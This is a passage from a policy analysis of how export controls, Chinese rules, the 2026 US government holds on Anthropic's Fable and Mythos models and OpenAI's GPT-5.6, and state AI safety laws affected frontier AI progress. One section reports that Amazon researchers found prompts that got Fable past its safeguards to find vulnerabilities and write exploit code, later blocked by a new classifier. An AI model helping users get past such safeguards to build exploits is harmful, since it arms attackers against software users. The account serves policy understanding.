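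But DeepSeek V3 is weak evidence that the controls failed. The H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023 and had the same processing performance as the H100, so the model is mostly evidence about the first version of the controls, which had an obvious gap. The $5.6 million covers one training run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. GPT-4o was also seven months old when DeepSeek V3 was released. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had already been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek V3 was roughly on that trend. Amodei supports export controls and his company competes with DeepSeek, but the comparison with GPT-4o is consistent with his argument.

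A shortage of chips can make a company more efficient and still slow it down. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has to be ten times as efficient as that rival to keep up. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips. Liang's remark about the embargo also suggests that DeepSeek would have preferred more chips to more ingenuity. Most likely, the shortage made DeepSeek more efficient but slowed it down overall.

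Changes in the gap over time don't show how large the loss is. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and grew afterwards. This would fit controls that took time to work, as older chips wore out or fell behind. But by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. There is also no useful comparison from before the controls, because they began nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

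The gap suggests an upper limit on how long the controls have delayed Chinese developers. If Chinese developers would not have overtaken the Americans without the controls, the delay is no longer than the present gap, which for released models is between three and ten months, depending on the test.

### Effects on the world frontier

The chip controls slowed the frontier only if Chinese developers would have taken the lead without them. For the controls to have delayed the best model anywhere by 30 days, those developers would have had to close the whole gap and then get a month ahead. Nothing in the evidence suggests that they were about to, but it is harder to be sure what they would have done if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips for four years.

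The controls could have brought American models forward a little, because the world's chip factories are full. IFP finds strong evidence that making new H200s for China uses capacity that would otherwise go to better chips for Americans. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same memory, and making 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 B200s. American buyers would therefore lose 1.7 times the processing performance that China gains from each H200. For a million newly made H200s, they would lose the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 7% of Nvidia's 2026 output. If compute grows fourfold a year, 7% of it is about three weeks of growth. If compute accounts for only 20% to 40% of progress, the effect on capability is closer to one week.

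Even that is probably too high. Nvidia already had hundreds of thousands of H200s in stock that few Americans wanted to buy, and IFP finds only weak evidence that selling those would leave US customers short. In the other direction, the controls cost Nvidia sales that could pay for research, but not many. Licensed sales of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, brought in $2.4 billion from China in the quarter to late October 2026, about 2% of revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

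Controls on Chinese developers could also slow the frontier indirectly, by increasing democracies' lead over China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they lead China, so a larger lead would give them more room to slow down. Qian doubts that they would use it. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. If she is right, wider controls would slow China without making Americans any more willing to slow down.

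### China's approval rules for chatbots

Beijing's first major limit on its own developers applied to products. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require a security assessment before the public launch of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Developers of these services must also register their algorithms. A technical standard from early 2024 gives an idea of the work involved. Under the standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

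Baidu presented its chatbot ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to the public until 31 August, five and a half months later. The timing suggests that the rule, rather than an unfinished product, caused the delay, although early users did find ERNIE Bot unimpressive. Several other companies, including SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai), opened their chatbots on the same day, and it is unlikely that they all solved their technical problems at once.

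The long waits delayed public access but had little effect on development, since the rules cover only public products. Some developers published their models' weights while they waited. Zhipu released a small open-weight model in March 2023, so programmers could use its work months before the public could use its chatbot. Approvals have since become routine. By the end of 2024, Chinese regulators had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. The rules may still take up engineers' time and delay individual products by weeks, but no recent wait seems to have been as long as the first.

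### Beijing's limits on buying American chips

Limits on buying chips could affect development much more. China wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and has discouraged them from buying Nvidia's even when Washington allows it. In July 2025, soon after the US agreed to license the H20, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and then urged companies to avoid it.

The same thing happened with the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in January 2026 Chinese officials told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. The officials had earlier asked companies to pause purchases while they considered requiring companies to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. At one point, though, Beijing reportedly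 agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each but that Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which was reportedly also worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the US so that Washington could collect its share.

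In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing allowed the first chips in under case-by-case import licenses. ByteDance and Tencent received some, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping Hopper chips to China without giving a reason.

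Financial Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the reported price of $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth more than $16 billion, but the $2.4 billion in the accounts would buy only about 89,000. The 600,000 figure may include chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sales, or it may be wrong.

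If ten Chinese companies had each received 75,000 H200s, together they would have had the equivalent of 750,000 more H100s, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for 2026 on Epoch AI's estimate. That would have added 85% to Huawei's output, equal to a little over five months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. The gain in capability would have been one or two months at most, since better algorithms matter more than compute and Chinese companies also had older chips and rented ones. For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres. But Washington was still blocking the much more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips, and it had created the uncertainty about supply that made Beijing want to do without American chips.

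Pressure to use Chinese chips may have delayed one frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to complete a training run on Huawei chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The report relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek also had trouble with its data, so it is unknown how much of the delay the chips caused.

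Beijing seems to accept such delays in exchange for independence. Chan told VOA he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. The plan depends on Huawei catching up with Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

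## The US government's holds on model releases in 2026

Until 2026, US export controls on AI mostly covered chips. In June the Commerce Department applied them to two models that Anthropic had just released, and for 18 days the public could not use what was then the most capable model on the market. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI to withhold its next model from most of its customers. No US law required either company to get approval before a release.

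### Testing before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had no power to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the companies provide versions with few or no guardrails so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. TRAINS, a task force that CAISI oversees, checks whether models can help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons, and its members come from several agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy.

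The administration did not disclose the details of these agreements or what it would do if a model performed poorly. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence when and how a model came out.

By then the White House had already objected to one release. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws, and had shared it with about 50 organisations that used it to fix their own software. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in late April the White House opposed a plan to add roughly 70 more. Officials cited security, but they also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve the newcomers and the government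 at once, a concern more about the government's own access than about safety. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional users with the government.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links the delay to calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order may have been scaled back less than that headline suggests. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

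*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, calls the arrangement "kind of mandatory" in an interview with Schneider (*Emergency Pod*, 2026).

The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is voluntary for developers. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The access period could therefore end well before a public launch.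 The order sets no penalty for a company that declines.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This stops agencies from using section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not bar them from relying on other laws. A White House official overstated this when telling Axios later that the order bars any such requirement. Section 5 preserves every power agencies have under other laws and prevents companies from enforcing the order in court. The order therefore left the government's powers to stop a release unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used a power it already had.

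### The directive on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, to defend their software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or provide it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

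The letter was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS, the bureau that runs the chip controls, can use one to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for some kind of transaction. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or consult anyone first. The letter could affect people inside the US because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The regulations don't treat lawful residents as foreign, so some Anthropic employees without US citizenship could probably have kept their access.

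Anthropic responded to a ban on foreign users by shutting off access for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since the ban also covered foreigners in the US. Many requests also don't come from a logged-in person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into their own tools and automated agents. An American firm's coding software could pass on a request from a foreign contractor, and Anthropic would see only the firm's account. Breaking the rule carried financial and civil penalties, so Anthropic switched off both models that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

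The Commerce Department's authority to do this is doubtful. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sees its answers but never its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its code. Harvard Law Review argues that this is hard to describe as a release of technology, especially since BIS had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Chinese companies rented American chips abroad under that same reading. The department could answer that distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner.

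Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, took a more favorable view of the legal authority, calling it plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic never challenged that authority in court, but another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

### How the controls ended

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could have checked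 it, because the models were all available to others.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the original safeguards, CAISI's findings are a poor justification for the shutdown.

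On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The permission also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the letter quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

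In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and compute for their research. Much of this extended what Anthropic was already doing with CAISI, but breaking a promise could now lead the government to restrict its best product again.

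### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, but OpenAI did not receive a letter like Anthropic's. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June.

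*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the process as the company sharing customers' names and the government giving feedback. According to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

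CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on general release, which they did on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* reported this as the administration giving OpenAI a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

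Lutnick had described the process differently. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when he lifted the controls on Fable, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Axios also reported that he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence of whether OpenAI had a free choice. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government first asked Anthropic to pause its release, and sent the letter when Anthropic refused. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks after that letter. It had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before the directive, so fear of a similar letter can't fully explain its cooperation. But it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious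 consequences.

### The effect on release

| Model | What the government did | Who had to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Objected to wider access | About 70 organisations | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 | Required an export licence | All customers | 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required an export licence | Vetted partners and foreign staff | 14 days for staff and listed US organisations |
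| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | Customers not on the approved list | Up to 13 days after the preview began |

The government clearly caused the Fable delay, because the model was already on sale and Anthropic restored it the day after the controls ended. The cause of OpenAI's delay is less certain. When it opened the preview on 26 June, OpenAI said that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the full launch. Those two weeks would have ended on 10 July, one day after the actual release. OpenAI may have planned those tests anyway, or it may have added them because it had to wait. The government may therefore have caused all, some or none of the 13-day delay. If OpenAI had originally meant to launch before 26 June, the delay was longer than 13 days.

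These waits were much shorter than the EU's wait for Claude 3 Opus on the web or China's wait for ERNIE Bot. But those delays each affected one region or country, while the directive cut off access to Fable for customers everywhere, including some who had already built it into their work. It also cut off access to Mythos for organisations using it to find and fix vulnerabilities. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that this loss of access hurt defenders.

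### The effect on development

The directive could have slowed work on Anthropic's next model by cutting off the company's foreign researchers. McGuire presumed that some of them had suddenly lost access to the model they worked on, but Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or how it handled their work.

Even so, foreign staff were barred from Mythos 5 for only 14 days, so Anthropic would have lost two weeks even if all research had stopped. A complete stop is very unlikely, since American staff could still use Mythos and everyone could use the older models. If AI was doubling Anthropic's pace, as METR's later estimate roughly implies, and the whole company lost all of that benefit, research would have run at half speed and lost seven days. If research slowed by a tenth, the loss was about a day and a half. All these figures are below the 30-day threshold, and the effect on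 the frontier would have been smaller still if OpenAI was close behind.

The licence requirement named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not cover the next model. The training run for Model 2, which ended in July, was probably under way during the shutdown. Some engineers must have left other work to build the new classifier. But shutting down Fable may have freed some compute for research, although many of its customers presumably switched to Anthropic's older models.

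For OpenAI there is even less sign of a slowdown. The request concerned customers, and its own staff could go on using GPT-5.6.

Such holds could more plausibly slow development by discouraging investment. McGuire worries that companies will stop spending on data centres if they think the government may block whatever they build. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that investors would lose confidence and that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would go home (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). These effects would take years to appear in full. But Anthropic went ahead with its share sale and completed two more training runs by October, so the shutdown did not cause an immediate retreat.

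Regular government testing could also delay every future release. If the government tested each new model for 30 days before its release, customers would get each one up to a month later. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, and companies could use the time for their own testing. Researchers inside the companies would not have to wait.

### Security and political leverage

Some people saw the directive as a way to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. The Pentagon was trying to influence how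 the military could use Claude rather than how fast Anthropic developed it. Anthropic lost customers because of the designation, but it didn't restrict the company's research.

The government's shifting explanations encouraged this suspicion. Officials first told Axios that they were worried about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The letter relied on rules about foreign military intelligence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern with it. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.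 When pressed, he said another part of the Commerce Department does such assessments, according to S&P Global.

The policy was also hard to reconcile with the administration's other decisions. The administration cut Britons and Canadians off from an AI model while it was licensing H200 chips for sale to China. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the directive "cartoonish" and said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

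The best evidence that the government was not simply punishing Anthropic is that officials also restricted OpenAI's model before its launch, though OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. The way the Anthropic dispute ended also fits a security motive. Lutnick lifted the controls after a technical fix and promises about testing, and the published terms included nothing the Pentagon had wanted on weapons or surveillance. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that some government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

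The government therefore most likely intervened in both cases because officials genuinely feared what these models could do in a cyberattack. Hostility may explain why officials gave Anthropic an order on a Friday evening but talked with OpenAI. But Anthropic had already released its model and refused to pause, so officials might have treated a friendlier company the same way.

### Power without a procedure

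The directive is strong evidence that the US government has some control over frontier AI, since one letter took the leading public model off the market within hours. Ball argues that the US now has an informal licensing system with no consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". No law requires approval, but a company with a very capable model would now be reckless to launch it without asking the government first.

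The government had no public standard for using this power. Hoefer points out that CAISI can already measure what a model can do, but that nobody has published which findings lead to which restrictions. He describes two possible standards. The government could restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, which is roughly how Anthropic defended Fable. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too, on the grounds that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second standard is easier to apply but would cover nearly every frontier model.

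Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a new model. The government evidently did not apply a rule that strict to GPT-5.6, but developers can't tell what rule it did apply. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the temporary controls were a step towards objective standards across the government. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with a transparent and fair process.

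A clear procedure would make the power more predictable without necessarily making AI much safer. The directive removed Fable from sale but left several models available that, in Anthropic's tests, could do what Amazon had reported. It also addressed only misuse by customers, not accidents during internal testing like the Hugging Face hack. It restricted use inside a developer by nationality, so a Canadian employee would have needed a licence to check Mythos 5's work, but an American could have kept running the model with no safeguards.

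## US laws on frontier AI safety

No AI safety statute played a part in the holds on Fable and GPT-5.6. Congress has never passed one for frontier models, so the binding US rules come from the states, mainly California and New York. Those rules mostly require developers to write documents and publish them or send them to an official. This delays a model only if the developer has to wait for an answer, which no state law now in force requires.

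### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was higher than any known model had reached, and ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The department was collecting reports by late January 2024.

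The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from industry. Ignoring such a demand carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Officials had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence suppliers, so a standing duty to report was unusual. Some Republicans and lobby groups questioned whether it was legal. The duty gave nobody the power to stop a training run, whatever the reports contained. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

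If reporting had held developers back, progress should have sped up after the revocation. On Epoch AI's index, growth sped up around April 2024, when companies were already reporting. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, but it came at least nine months after the order ended, and METR attributes it mostly to the company's use of AI in its own research. This evidence can't rule out a delay of a few days, because too much else changed in those years. Still, a company that has already tested its model loses little time by sending the results to the federal government.

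### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) adds that the bill would have banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first serious violation and up to 30% for later ones.

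Several of these provisions could have caused delay. A company would have had to finish its protocol before it started training, and a cautious one might have delayed releasing a finished model while its lawyers decided what "unreasonable" meant. Myrow's 2024 radio report, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng objecting that developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what they were supposed to do. His objection is serious because this kind of legal uncertainty probably explains most of the late model releases in Europe under the GDPR. Ng's other warning, that the bill could stifle a young industry, is weaker because few young companies spend $100 million on a training run, though some build on models from companies that do.

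California's SB 1047 divided opinion within both the Democratic Party and the AI industry. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat from San Francisco, opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it although he owned an AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so any estimate of how much it would have slowed AI development is a guess.

### SB 53

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

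SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. But the company must follow the methods it sets out, and the framework must cover extensive use inside the company as well as public release (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The requirement to follow the framework is the only way SB 53 could delay a model. If a developer writes that it will not release a model before certain tests are complete, releasing it earlier breaks the law. The developer can avoid this by promising less, or by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

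SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

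| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol and means of full shutdown | No condition |
| Before release | Risk assessment and reasonable safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Report on the model; whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used outside evaluators |
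| Who has duties | Developers, compute providers and auditors | Developers |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing state offices |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |
| Could delay training? | Yes | Hardly |
| Could delay release? | Yes | Only through the company's own promises |

A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of agent time a day, which adds up to $1 million in about 14 months. Violations may also go undetected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

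### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework, while keeping its older safety policy. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, prepare one submission for the law and a different one "for real". thezvi also worries that developers could easily game compulsory risk reports if they chose to.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to split their safety promises between two documents. A company that breaks a promise in its legally required framework risks a fine, while breaking the same promise in a separate policy risks only embarrassment. A careful lawyer would advise putting the promises that are easiest to keep in the framework and the rest in the policy. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a voluntary policy needs room for experiments that nobody would want a court to enforce. But because companies can choose which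 promises are legally enforceable, SB 53 may not bind Anthropic to its most demanding commitments, which are the ones most likely to delay a model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly softened. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an early draft also required outside audits, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later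 ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has been able to enforce it yet.

Illinois went a little further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still groups it with the California and New York laws because all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company can keep training a model during an audit, so even the Illinois requirement would delay a model only if the audit found a problem that the company felt it had to fix first.

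### Cost and delay so far

There is no official evidence on what SB 53 has cost developers or whether it has delayed anything. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must produce an annual report with anonymised figures on safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The report will contain little about costs. For now, the judgment that the law has not slowed anyone down is based on its text and on what companies have done since it took effect.

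The evidence suggests that US laws on frontier AI safety have slowed development very little. The leading developers already tested their models before release and published safety policies, and CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were those that mirrored industry practice. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October 2026 with SB 53 in force. Lawyers and safety staff must have spent time on the paperwork, and some of them might otherwise have worked on the models. But METR's assessment found no bottleneck at Anthropic that this work would have made worse. To delay the frontier by 30 days, the paperwork would have had to hold up a training run or a large part of the research, and SB 53 has no rule that would do that.

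California's SB 53 may matter more later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as gathering evidence for future policy. They accept that it should not be the final measure, and say California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 could not slow development by itself, but it will have contributed to a slowdown if the reports reveal a danger and legislators respond with a stricter law that does.

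### Why the lighter bill passed

One explanation for the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is that only rules that don't slow development can pass. CSIS's comparison of state bills partly supports this, since the strictest bills failed and the modest ones became law. None of the newer bills it compares in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

The other explanation is that lawmakers started with transparency because it was the better policy. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned experts to advise on what to do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The reasoning is that rules written too early may lock in the wrong tests, while waiting leaves people unprotected, so the state should first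 make companies disclose what they know.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a similar case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could have created pointless work while missing the main danger. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, and he proposed mandatory third-party testing for four kinds of risk and a government power to block models that fail. A company that only wanted weak rules would have had little reason to propose this, although Anthropic's earlier support for transparency laws had placed little burden on it.

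A preference for transparency and a concession to opponents could each explain why the shutdown requirement and the release ban were dropped, but the removal of audits from SB 53 is harder to explain by a preference for transparency. Audits produce evidence without stopping anyone from training, so a lawmaker who wanted transparency on its merits should have kept them, and the experts Newsom commissioned favoured outside evaluation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the bill's author narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". He removed audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust some of the law's terms by regulation. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

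The law's broad design may well have been a sincere choice, but opposition best explains why the law lacks the means to verify what companies disclose. Strict rules can pass a state legislature. California's and New York's both passed bans on releasing dangerously risky models, though a veto stopped California's ban and the governor's amendments stopped New York's. Illinois later passed compulsory audits with Anthropic's support. No state has yet enacted a rule that makes a frontier developer wait for permission.

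### Attempts to override state laws

Several attempts to slow AI regulation have failed. In 2025 Congress considered putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, then dropped it. According to AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, legislators also removed a provision that would have overridden state AI laws from the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order couldn't repeal state laws, and SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

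In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, in a four-page framework. By June, supporters were offering federal safety rules in return. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, partly because of what Claude Mythos could do. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years on how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to turn the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal ones and to override California's law on publishing summaries of training data.

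Senate negotiators worked on a similar exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, given the federal government the power to block unsafe models, and overridden state laws.

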